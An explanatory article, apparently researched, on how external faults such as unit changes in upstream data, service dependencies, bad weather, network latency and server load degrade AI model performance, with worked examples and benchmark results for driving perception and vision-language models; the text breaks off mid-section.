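# How weather, networks and connected systems degrade AI performance, and how design limits the damage

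## How a model can fail when nothing in it has changed

An AI model in use is one part of a larger system. Sensors, databases and other programs supply its inputs, a network carries them, and another company's computer often runs the model. Developers usually freeze the model before they release it, but the rest of the system keeps changing. Fog settles on a road, a connection drops, or a hospital replaces its records software. Any of these can make the model's output worse, sometimes dangerously, even though nothing inside the model has changed. Engineers work on this problem under several names (dependability, data validation, robustness), and their remedies range from simple checks on incoming data to vehicles that pull over and stop.

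### A duration in the wrong unit

A bank might use a model to score card payments for fraud. One input is the number of seconds the customer spent on the payment page, and a long visit raises the score a little. The number comes from a web log that another team runs. One day that team switches the log to milliseconds, without knowing that the fraud model uses the field. For a customer who spent 40 seconds on the page, the model now receives 40,000, as if the visit had lasted about eleven hours.

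The effect depends on the kind of model. Suppose it is a logistic regression in which the log-odds of fraud equal −4 plus 0.01 for each second on the page. A value of 40 gives log-odds of −3.6, or a probability of about 2.7%. A value of 40,000 gives log-odds of 396, a probability so close to 100% that any computer would display it as 100%, and the bank blocks practically every payment. This is disruptive, but customers will call to report it within minutes.

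The problem would be harder to notice with a decision tree, which compares the input with a set of thresholds. If the highest threshold is 300 seconds, a switch to milliseconds puts every visit longer than 0.3 seconds above it, so the model treats all customers as if they had stayed for more than five minutes. The scores still look plausible, though they are somewhat off on average, and the model loses whatever information the length of the visit used to provide. Neither type of model produces an error message, because 40,000 is a valid input.

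The bank is invented, but Ericsson Cognitive Labs' *Prophet* (2026) describes a real case of the same kind. The team was forecasting many series with Prophet, an open-source library, and some forecasts failed badly while others on similar data came out fine. The dates had been loaded with two different tools. One stored them in nanoseconds and the other in microseconds, but Prophet's code divided by a billion either way. With microseconds, every date came out a thousand times too small, which stretches a weekly cycle to 7,000 days, or about 19 years. The overall trend still looked reasonable, and training finished without a warning. When the engineers compared the two tables of data, a standard equality test passed because it compares values and ignores the type in which the computer stores them. Version 1.3.0 of the library stopped assuming that dates are in nanoseconds.

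Etsy's *The Problem with Timeseries Data in Machine Learning Feature Systems* describes how engineers at the online marketplace caught a similar mismatch before it did harm. A colleague warned them that several common data tools would read their new millisecond timestamps as nanoseconds, so they dropped the timestamp type and sent a plain integer instead. This goes against the advice of Sculley, Holt and colleagues in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, who list raw numbers with no attached meaning as a warning sign. A label helps only if every program reads it the same way, which wasn't the case at Etsy. But with a plain integer, people have to look up the unit in documentation or remember it, and relying on that is how the bank got into trouble.

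### Terms

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues name the stages in this chain of events. The cause is a fault, the wrong state that results is an error, and the departure from correct service is a failure. At the bank, the change of unit is the fault, the 40,000 in the model's input is the error, and the wrong fraud score is the failure. Many errors never become failures. If the model gave no weight to the length of the visit, the 40,000 would not affect the score.

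An *external fault* is a cause of failure outside the model and its code, such as fog, a lost connection or a changed database. An *upstream system*, such as the bank's web log, is one whose output the model uses as input, directly or through other systems. An *interface* is where data or requests pass between the model and another system.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers trained or tested it on. The change of unit produces an extreme shift. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives a more ordinary example, in which a driverless train's model detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists because the training data contained none. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the stated set of road, weather, place and time conditions in which its automated system should work. Conditions within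 that domain can still be rare in the training data. If a shuttle's stated domain includes light rain but its training data contained hardly any, the maker has promised something the data do not support.

A failure is *loud* if it produces an error message, a timeout or a crash. It is *silent* if the system passes on a well-formed but wrong value with no error signal. Avižienis and colleagues call these signaled and unsignaled failures, but they reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. That is nearly the opposite of the usage here, because a dead system soon triggers a timeout.

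According to another textbook chapter, *Robust AI*, traditional software often fails loudly, while machine learning often fails silently. This holds as a rule of thumb because a model does arithmetic, which works on any numeric input of the right shape. But Prophet's date conversion, which was traditional software, also failed silently.

External faults differ from attacks in that nobody intends the harm, though the physical events can look much the same. Dirt on a camera may hide an obstacle from a train's vision model, and a sticker on the platform, which *Planning for Mistakes* gives as an example of an attack, may make the model detect an obstacle that does not exist. Engineers can estimate from weather records how often fog will occur, but an attacker picks the input that does the most damage, so a model with 99.99% accuracy in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack.

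These failures are harder to distinguish from ordinary bugs. A bug in the model's own code produces wrong results from correct inputs. Prophet gave good forecasts as long as the dates came in nanoseconds, so the trigger was external. But Ericsson's engineers are also right to blame the library, whose code relied on an undocumented assumption that dates would be in nanoseconds. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. These failures therefore normally involve both an external trigger and an internal weakness.

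### Four routes from outside change to output

A model can fail because its input is degraded. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of a camera image, so the pixels carry less information about the road, even though they still arrive on time and still represent brightness. Most of these failures trigger no error because the image format is intact. A developer can test for very dark or blurred images and distrust the model when an image fails, but any such test needs a threshold, and a moderately bad image may pass.

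The input can also be missing or late. This is the easiest of these failures to notice when a request times out and a log records it. But programmers often fill gaps with a zero, an average or the last known value, which hides the failure. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to the model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products. Uber reports that many of its severe incidents begin with upstream changes, including unexpected nulls (empty fields), distribution shifts and changes in the structure of the data.

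On the third route, the input arrives complete and on time, but its meaning has changed. An obvious example is a time field that switches from seconds to milliseconds. A less obvious cause, which Sculley and colleagues point out, is an improvement upstream. Suppose a model was trained on readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees high. If a technician repairs the thermometer, the model is then two degrees out. The technician did nothing wrong and may not know the model exists, because systems often take data from a shared file or log without its owner's knowledge. Sculley and colleagues call such systems undeclared consumers.

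The last way a model can fail is through the service that computes its answers. Many developers no longer run models themselves but send requests over a network to a provider, who can update the model, send the request to a different version, or go offline. In the first two cases the model behind the service has changed, but nothing in the developer's own product has. Hardware can also cause errors, because a flipped bit in a processor can corrupt a calculation even when the stored model is intact. *Robust AI* describes a conspicuous failure from February 2017, when an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, mistyped a command during routine maintenance and shut down servers that the voice assistant Alexa depended on, so Alexa stopped responding.

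It is hard to say how often each route causes trouble. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, claims that most real-world failures start in the systems around the model. He may well be right, but he gives no counts. There is better evidence that the faults themselves are common. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the successive batches of data on which companies retrain their models almost always contain some corrupted features (input variables). Only some of these faults matter, and the researchers add that it is hard to judge when a batch is bad enough to block, since a team that blocks too often ends up with a stale model.

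### The arithmetic of a dependency chain

Loud failures at least lend themselves to calculation. Suppose a model's answer needs five services in a row, for example a network link, a login service, a customer database, a feature store (a database of ready-made model inputs) and the server that runs the model. All five are hard dependencies in the terms of AWS's *Availability with dependencies*: without any one of them there is no answer. If service $i$ is available a fraction $a_i$ of the time and the services fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product

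$$A = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_n .$$

With five services at 99.9% availability each, $A = 0.999^5 \approx 0.995$. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the chain is down for about 3.6 hours, although each service alone is down for only 43 minutes. The total is close to the sum of the five downtimes because the expected overlap between outages reduces it by only about 26 seconds.

Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017), in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*, note that a cloud service can depend on dozens of underlying systems, some of which depend on each other. Thirty hard dependencies, each available 99.9% of the time, would reduce the chain's availability to about 97%, or 21 hours of downtime a month. Engineers at Google therefore work backwards from an availability target. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, give the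 example of a service that aims for 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five critical dependencies, each at 99.999%, together use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own mistakes. Their rule of thumb is therefore that a dependency should offer one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it.

AWS warns that the product gives only an order of magnitude, partly because services often do better than their contracts promise. The calculation also treats failures as independent, although Treynor and colleagues say that the correlation between them is never zero. For a chain, correlation reduces average downtime. If all five services always failed at the same moments, the chain would be down for 43 minutes a month instead of 3.6 hours. But correlated failures can also take down many services at once, as when an outage at Cloudflare, a company that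 carries web traffic for many others, takes down sites that seem to have nothing in common. Backup copies with a shared cause of failure also protect far less than the multiplication suggests.

A larger limitation is that the calculation covers only loud failures. The monitors behind availability figures mostly count errors, timeouts and slow responses, although in principle an outage could include any period of wrong answers. A web log that sends milliseconds passes all three checks, so the chain's measured availability could be its usual 99.5% in a month when every fraud score at the bank was wrong. Including silent failures requires a second number for each service, the share $q_i$ of its responses that are correct. If every response matters to the output and the errors are independent, the chance of an answer that is both delivered and right is the product of all the $a_i q_i$. Contracts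 commonly state $a_i$, but hardly anyone knows $q_i$. For the one field that the bank's model used, $q_i$ fell from about 1 to 0 in a day while $a_i$ did not change.

Silent failures can last longer than outages, which makes this worse. The Google example allows two minutes for monitoring to detect an outage, five for an engineer to start looking and ten for a fix. A silent failure lasts until somebody notices it, which might take months with the decision tree.

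### Controlling the cause and controlling the response

Developers often describe a failure of this kind as outside their control, but how much control they have varies. They can do nothing about fog, for example. A company that rents a model cannot stop the provider from updating it, but it can choose the provider and negotiate notice of changes. The bank's fraud team could have asked the web-log team, in the same building, to announce changes to the field.

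Even when the cause of a failure is beyond anyone's control, an engineer can decide beforehand how the system will respond. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that loses its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and continues using cameras at a lower speed and a greater distance from possible obstacles. Treynor and colleagues similarly say that a company should identify the factors it cannot control, such as outside code libraries and third-party data, so that it can soften their effects. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a team keep a frozen copy of an upstream signal until it has checked the new version, though this means working with older data in the meantime.

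The bank had a cheaper option. A single line of code that rejects any visit longer than an hour would have caught every customer who spent more than 3.6 seconds on the page. Its absence is the vulnerability that Avižienis and colleagues have in mind, and they observe that such gaps are sometimes deliberate, because protection costs money or makes a system less convenient. A developer can be blameless for the change of unit and still have decided, knowingly, to go without the check. (The opposite defence, that the upstream team should have warned everyone, is weaker than it sounds if that team had no list of who was using its data.)

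### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory tests are the best way to isolate a cause. Researchers can keep the model and the scenes fixed, add fog, and attribute the drop in accuracy to the fog, although the fog may be artificial. Measurements of hosted models detect changes that affected paying users, but usually do not show which component changed. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a fault to see how a system responds, shows what happens after a tool returns a wrong value or none, but not how often tools do that. Field studies of health models come closest to measuring the harm itself, but a hospital's patients, software and staff habits may all change in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate. Incident files on vehicles record events serious enough to report, generally without a count of uneventful trips for comparison. Engineers' own accounts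 can follow a fault step by step through logs that no outsider sees, but the company decides which accounts to publish and can only write up failures that somebody noticed.

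## Laboratory tests of perception in bad weather

Most automated cars sense the road with some mix of cameras, lidar and radar, and bad weather affects each differently. A camera only collects the light that reaches it, while lidar and radar send out a signal and time its return. Lidar uses laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves, which in a typical car radar are about four millimetres long, several thousand times the wavelength of the laser.

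### What weather does to each sensor

The difference in wavelength matters most in fog. *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review, modelled how much signal each sensor loses with distance. Fog weakens the lidar signal heavily because the droplets are close in size to the laser's wavelength and scatter the light, while radar passes through almost unaffected. In rain, radar loses more signal than lidar, though neither loses much. Droplets also reflect part of the lidar pulse, so the sensor records points where there is only air. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that such reflections are almost negligible for a 77 GHz car radar. Radar, however, gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape.

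Cameras do worst overall. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) rates the effect of each condition on each sensor, with higher numbers for stronger effects. Fog with visibility below 500 metres is rated 4 for cameras and 0 for radar, strong light 5 and 0, and dirt over the sensor 5 and 2. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) points out that glare saturates the camera. A saturated pixel shows only that the light was too bright, and later processing can't recover the lost detail. Dirt hides part of the view until somebody cleans it off.

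Snow can interfere with sensors both as it falls and by sticking to them. Falling flakes have very little effect on lidar beyond about ten metres, according to earlier work summarised in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021). But *RADIATE* (2020), a driving dataset, reports that heavy snowfall could block its sensors within three minutes.

### The standard fog model

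To add fog to a clear camera image, researchers commonly use a formula from atmospheric optics:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and $J$ is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. $A$ is the brightness of the fog, lit by the sky. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance $d$ to the object and on $\beta$, the extinction coefficient, which is higher in thicker fog.

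If $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, visibility is about 100 metres, by the usual convention that visibility ends where contrast has fallen to 5%. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) classes this as dense fog. In this example, a dark car has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road behind it 120, and the fog 200. In clear air the car and the road differ by 80 levels.

At 20 metres, $t = e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. The car appears at about 112 and the road at 156, a difference of 44 levels. The car looks washed out but is still easy to see. At 80 metres, $t = e^{-2.4} \approx 0.09$. The car now appears at about 185 and the road at 193, a difference of only 7 levels before rounding, which is small enough for sensor noise to hide. The original difference is multiplied by $t$ whatever the brightness of the fog.

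A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction of its signal that survives is $t^2$, where $t$ is the fraction of light that survives one crossing. If the fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light, 30% of the signal survives at 20 metres and less than 1% at 80 metres.

The formula assumes even fog and requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not supply. Some tests therefore use a simpler method. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) blends each image with a patchy haze at an opacity between 40% and 80%. The opacity does not depend on distance, so a car at 20 metres ends up as faint as one at 80. Real fog leaves the nearest objects fairly clear, and those are usually the ones a driver must react to first.

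### How corruption benchmarks work

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for these tests in 2019 with ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes how they applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include fog, frost and snow, as well as blur, noise and compression damage. The corrupted images keep the correct labels of the original photographs, so nobody has to label them again.

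They scored each model by its corruption error. For a corruption $c$, this is the model's error rate $E$ summed over the five severities $s$, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average of a model's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 80% of the foggy images and a newer model mislabels 40%. The newer model's corruption error for fog is 40/80, or 50%, whether it mislabels 5% of clear images or 39%. A model can therefore improve its score by being more accurate in general. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that much of the apparent progress on ImageNet-C comes from such general gains in accuracy.

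The severity levels are also rough. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest one because it often hides the object completely. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that the same nominal level may affect models differently. According to the same survey, *LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C often no longer differs from the training data of models trained on web images, and offers a harder set of corruptions instead.

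Also in 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues, motivated by winter driving, applied the method to object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them. Researchers still use their corrupted images, known as COCO-C. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) includes them among eight robustness tests.

The largest successor is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models (models that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel). Its main measure is a model's worst score across all corruptions at a given severity. This suits safety better than an average, because a car can crash if its model fails on just one kind of corruption. Detectors that did better on clear images also tended to do better on corrupted ones, but robustness had improved more slowly than accuracy on clear images.

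All the detectors had very low worst-case scores at the middle severity. They performed reasonably on most corruptions, though well below their level on clear images, but failed almost completely on a few, including two kinds of motion blur and a simulated fog that accounts for scene depth. The researchers kept these corruptions in the score because they consider them very realistic. When nearly every detector fails on the same simulated fog, the simulation may be part of the reason, but only tests in real fog could show whether it is.

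### 3D detection and sensor fusion

A car must also locate objects in space. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which camera-based 3D detection dropped sharply under fog, snow, low light and motion blur. The size of the drop varied with the model's design. Dirt and raindrops on the lens also caused significant losses.

The usual remedy is sensor fusion, in which a model combines several sensors so that one can make up for another. Adding a camera to lidar helps, but *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that such systems often remain fragile when weather heavily corrupts the lidar's points, which is the argument for adding radar. Some designs weight each sensor according to the conditions, or switch sensors off at random during training so that the model learns to manage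 without them. According to *RAF* (2026), however, earlier methods that fuse camera, lidar and radar did not deal with weather that blocks only part of the camera's view.

How much fusion helps depends on the model and the data. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew lidar and radar readings as overhead maps and gave them to three models as extra images. On questions about where things were, the extra sensors raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, from 44.4% to 48.9%. The other two models, both built for driving, gained 1.8 and 0.7 points. On questions about risk and what to do next, no model gained more than 1.6 points.

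On a second set of driving data, lidar helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B far more, raising its accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% at night and from 55.9% to 62.9% in rain. But DriveLMM-o1, a driving model fine-tuned on camera images alone, scored about 0.2 points lower with lidar than without it. So extra sensors are of little use to a model that has not learned to interpret their data. Snow on the front of the car can also block several sensors at once, so they are not independent backups.

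### Vision-language models and the missing image

Developers are also testing vision-language models for driving. These models take images and text as input and answer in words, so a person can ask one what an image shows and why it would brake. But such a model can give a sensible answer about driving without using the image.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of more than 20,000 questions, under 17 conditions: clear images, 15 kinds of corruption, and no visible image. Most models scored about as well on corrupted images as on clear ones, but human volunteers scored worse on the corrupted images. Their score on questions about the car's planned behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1.

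Taken alone, this could mean the models see through fog better than people do. That explanation is tested by the no-image condition, in which the researchers replaced each picture with a black rectangle and asked three-option multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving. Guessing would get about 33% right, and people with clear images got 93.3%.

| Model | Clear image | Black image |
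|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and the smaller Qwen2-VL scored nearly as well without the image, because the question text contained clues such as which camera had captured the object and where it was in the frame. The other three models fell to chance level or below, so they must have been using the image. On open questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with a black image, but this is weaker evidence because another language model graded the answers and may have rewarded fluent text.

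When the question itself mentioned the weather, such as by asking about important objects on "the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy under snow fell by 8 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 32, partly because models began to reply that they could not tell from the image. The benchmark counts that reply as an error, though in a car it might be the best answer available. These models rarely gave it unless someone first told them the image was bad.

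GPT-4o is now old, and later studies have mostly tested newer but smaller models. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, took 24 clear daytime scenes and made a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each. They asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average, the models changed their answer in only 29.2% of the pairs of clear and altered images, with rates ranging from 13.4% (Moondream 2B) to 39.3% (PaliGemma 3B).

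These rates are hard to judge on their own because many answers should stay the same when it starts to rain, and the measure counts changes for the worse and for the better equally. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, yet its overall accuracy was nearly 12 points below the best model's. Moondream's results on unaltered photographs are more informative. It was right 80.2% of the time on night scenes, where "yes, turn on the headlights" is usually correct, but only 36.6% on clear days. A habit of recommending caution would produce this pattern. Without an image, some models still gave confident driving advice, while others refused inconsistently.

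Mammen and colleagues tested the accuracy and confidence of five models of up to 10 billion parameters under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from the French driving theory test, no corruption moved any model's accuracy by much more than two points, probably because a model can answer many of them by knowing the rules. Questions that required counting or locating objects were harder. Glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these from 42.1% to 29.5% and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If that gap was all overconfidence, the model was about 92% sure of its answers without glare and 93% sure with it, so the drop in accuracy did not show in its confidence.

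Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a model that predicts a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of it. Over 1,996 recorded drives, the predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the real car's path with clear images and 2.09 metres in simulated dense fog. Individual cases changed more than these averages suggest. The fog altered the explanation in about a third of the drives, though the researchers counted even a single changed word. Across all eight disturbances in the study, the path shifted about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same (roughly 2.7 metres per point against 0.5, spread over the path's 64 points).

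### Simulated weather and real weather

Nearly all of these results come from artificial weather for practical reasons. Fog is rare in most places and hard to predict, so the RADIATE team recorded it whenever they encountered it. They collected 34 minutes of driving in snow but labelled only three of them.

The best check on simulation is to score the same models on artificially corrupted images and on real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) did this for segmentation models, using the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C and real driving images recorded in adverse conditions from the *ACDC* (2021) dataset. Average scores across all the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with scores in real bad weather, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The researchers conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable way to compare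 models.

The results varied widely between single conditions. Artificial snow had a correlation of 0.87 with real snow, but artificial fog had a correlation of only 0.35 with real fog. The fog test therefore accounts for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation between models in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better (0.68) than artificial fog did. Changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). A developer could use the whole set of corruptions to choose between two models, but should not rely on the fog score alone to decide whether a car may drive in fog. Even a high correlation does not show how far accuracy will drop.

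Training on synthetic fog has the same problem. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compared a detector trained only on clear images with two trained on synthetic fog. The clear-weather detector did slightly better on real fog. Errors in the estimated distances may be one reason, since the fog formula uses those distances to set the amount of haze.

Simulated rain is hard to compare with natural rain. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), for example, defines heavy rain as 1,000 groups of streaks with a transmission of 0.8, which can't be checked against weather station measurements. Physical test sites that spray real water specify a rainfall intensity, but the rain that falls may not match it. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes measuring the sprayed rain, comparing it with natural rain, and then checking that both degrade perception in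 the same way. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded camera, lidar and radar signals from a test car in controlled, repeatable rain and fog, then developed a method to detect which parts of a sensor's data have degraded and how badly.

Simulations also build in assumptions about which sensors will work in bad weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three densities of fog, degrades the camera and lidar data but deliberately leaves the radar data unchanged. Fog has little effect on real radar, but the dataset cannot reveal any weakness that radar does have. *FogDrive* recommends checking any result against real measurements.

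ObsDriveBench uses real drives in rain, sleet, snow and fog instead of simulation. Yan and colleagues tested 14 existing models on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, and the results resemble those from artificial weather. Most models were good at choosing a cautious action when visibility was poor. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always. But GPT-5 identified the source of the risk in only 53% of cases and correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe in 54%. (Gemini scored 68% and 72%, though it had also helped to write and label the questions.) A model that always recommends caution could do well on the first kind of question, so the other two are better tests of its understanding of the road.

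The researchers' figures do not support their claim that most models do best in normal weather. In their breakdown by weather of questions about how well each sensor could observe an object, only four of the 11 existing models scored highest in normal conditions. Two of those four have the same weather scores as each other, which looks like a copying error. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet. Different drives produce different questions, and some are easier. Tests that use real recordings cannot avoid this, because nobody can film the same traffic again without the bad weather.

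### What the remedies gain and cost

Training on real bad weather looks more promising than training on synthetic fog. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on drives in normal weather and then on drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow. On their own benchmark, its average score on spatial questions rose from 49% to 84%, and it also got better at identifying what the sensors could observe, including in normal weather. Most of that gain did not carry over to other data. On DriveBench, the trained model beat the original in all 20 comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points. In real rain, with only a camera, it did slightly worse than the original (54.3% against 55.9%). In these tests, the training did not harm performance on clear images, but it did not make the model reliable in bad weather generally.

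Repairing the image before or during processing has helped less. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard methods of cleaning up the input and found only marginal improvements, none statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mammen and colleagues used a method that strengthens the parts of the image the model already attends to. On the questions about counting and locating objects, it raised the accuracy of Alpamayo 1.5, another NVIDIA driving model, by 8 points with clear images and by 4 in fog. The same method lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision by 4 points with clear images and by more than 2 in fog. A developer would have to test the method on each model, in good weather as well as bad.

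The choice of architecture seems to matter more than size. In SemSegBench & DetecBench, models built on transformers withstood corruption better than most of those built on convolutional networks, an older design. They were also slightly more accurate on clear images. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect. ObsDriveBench also shows no consistent advantage for larger vision-language models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 8-billion version in all three groups of questions, while the 38-billion InternVL3 did worse than its 8-billion version in all three.

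Larger models are also slower in any weather. Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters, and in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's experiments it took 8 to 15 seconds on a single data-centre chip to plan the next 6.4 seconds of driving. A production system would need to be far faster. Because of this need for speed, Mammen and colleagues studied only models of this size or smaller.

### Hazards outside the image

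Adding fog to a recording changes only the pixels, so the other cars keep their clear-day speed and the road stays dry. *Lost in Fog* treats the path the real car took in the original recording as correct, so a model that slows down for the fog is counted as making an error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that some of the measured error could be sensible caution, though they think the largest shifts are too erratic for that.

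These tests don't cover flooded roads, the hazard that led to a recall at the robotaxi company Waymo. A camera may capture the water clearly, but the car has to estimate its depth, and none of the 15 standard corruptions tests that ability. Ice poses a similar problem because it lengthens the braking distance without necessarily changing the image.

The tests also leave out the driver, who may get a warning too late to use it. This was a concern in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility. In the worked example, a dark car at 80 metres is barely detectable in dense fog. A driver travelling at 100 km/h would reach a stationary car at that distance in less than three seconds. A benchmark that scores single images counts the detection as a success, even if the system takes two of those seconds to start handing over control.

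## Measurements of models reached over a network

The models in the weather tests received each image directly. When a product sends its data to a provider's computer instead, the answer also depends on the connection and on how the provider runs the model.

### What a connection does to data

*Latency* is the time data takes to cross a connection, and *jitter* is how much that time varies. Receivers often even out jitter by holding data briefly, which adds latency. Networks split data into packets, and *packet loss* is the share of packets that never arrive. The receiver can request a lost packet again, which takes time, or continue without it, as live video usually does, which can leave a gap in the picture. *Bandwidth* is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second needs about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than most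 mobile connections can send, so a car has to compress its video. Strong compression removes detail, and compression damage is one of the 15 standard corruptions in the image tests.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If 300 milliseconds (ms) pass between the camera recording an image and a command based on it reaching the brakes, the car has moved 13.9 × 0.3 ≈ 4.2 metres. A pedestrian who is 20 metres away in the image is by then less than 16 metres away. Unless each image carries its recording time, this error goes unnoticed, because the outdated image that the remote model receives is still sharp and complete.

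### Remote driving

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured how such a delay affects steering. A simulated car sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a second computer, which located the lane markings and sent back commands to hold the lane at 30 km/h. The steering program was conventional and used no learned model. The researchers added a fixed delay to the video, the commands or both, and ran 30 trips at each setting. Each total delay below is the sum of the median delays they measured in the two directions.

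| Delay added to video | Delay added to commands | Total delay, roughly | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 70 ms | 30 of 30 |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 28 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 15 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 295 ms | 11 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 295 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 3 of 30 |

At 30 km/h the car travels only 1.8 metres in 220 ms, but that delay ruined half the trips because the steering corrections repeatedly came too late. Suppose the car drifts left and the remote program steers right. By the time the program receives an image of the car back in the middle of the lane, the car has kept turning for another fifth of a second and is too far to the right. The next correction is also late, and the swings can grow until the car leaves its lane. The first failures came in curves, where the car needs the most steering.

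In Khalil and Kwon's tests, the largest drop in completed trips, from 28 to 15, came between measured one-way video delays of 136 and 211 ms. An engineer who measures latency on a real link should compare it with these figures. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms, but those are the delays they added to a link that already took about 62 ms, and half the trips had already failed with 150 ms added. The two settings with a total delay of about 295 ms gave similar results, which suggests that the total matters more than the direction in which the delay occurs, though 30 trips are too few to be sure.

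The delay in these runs was constant, with no packet loss and no other traffic. *Task-Evidence Authority Routing*, or *TEAR* (2026), covers packet loss in a simulation of a person remotely guiding a robot that handles oranges. Moderate loss made little difference, while severe loss lowered the success rate. Longer latency mostly made the successful attempts slower. A robot arm can usually pause until the operator catches up, but a car in a bend can't, so the delay one can tolerate is a poor guide to the delay the other can.

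Nobody has a general safe limit for human remote drivers either. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) notes that earlier studies linked congestion and sudden latency to unstable steering, late braking and disoriented operators. It adds that the effect on how accurately operators control the vehicle remains largely unstudied. These experiments also involve one machine at a time, so they do not cover a fault that stops many vehicles at once, as happened to Baidu's robotaxis.

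### How server load can change an answer

A hosted language model may answer the same question differently at a busy hour, even when the connection works perfectly. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, and in 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to changes in server load.

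A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because its GPU (the chip that runs the model) is most efficient when it processes many requests at once. Batches are larger when more people are using the server.

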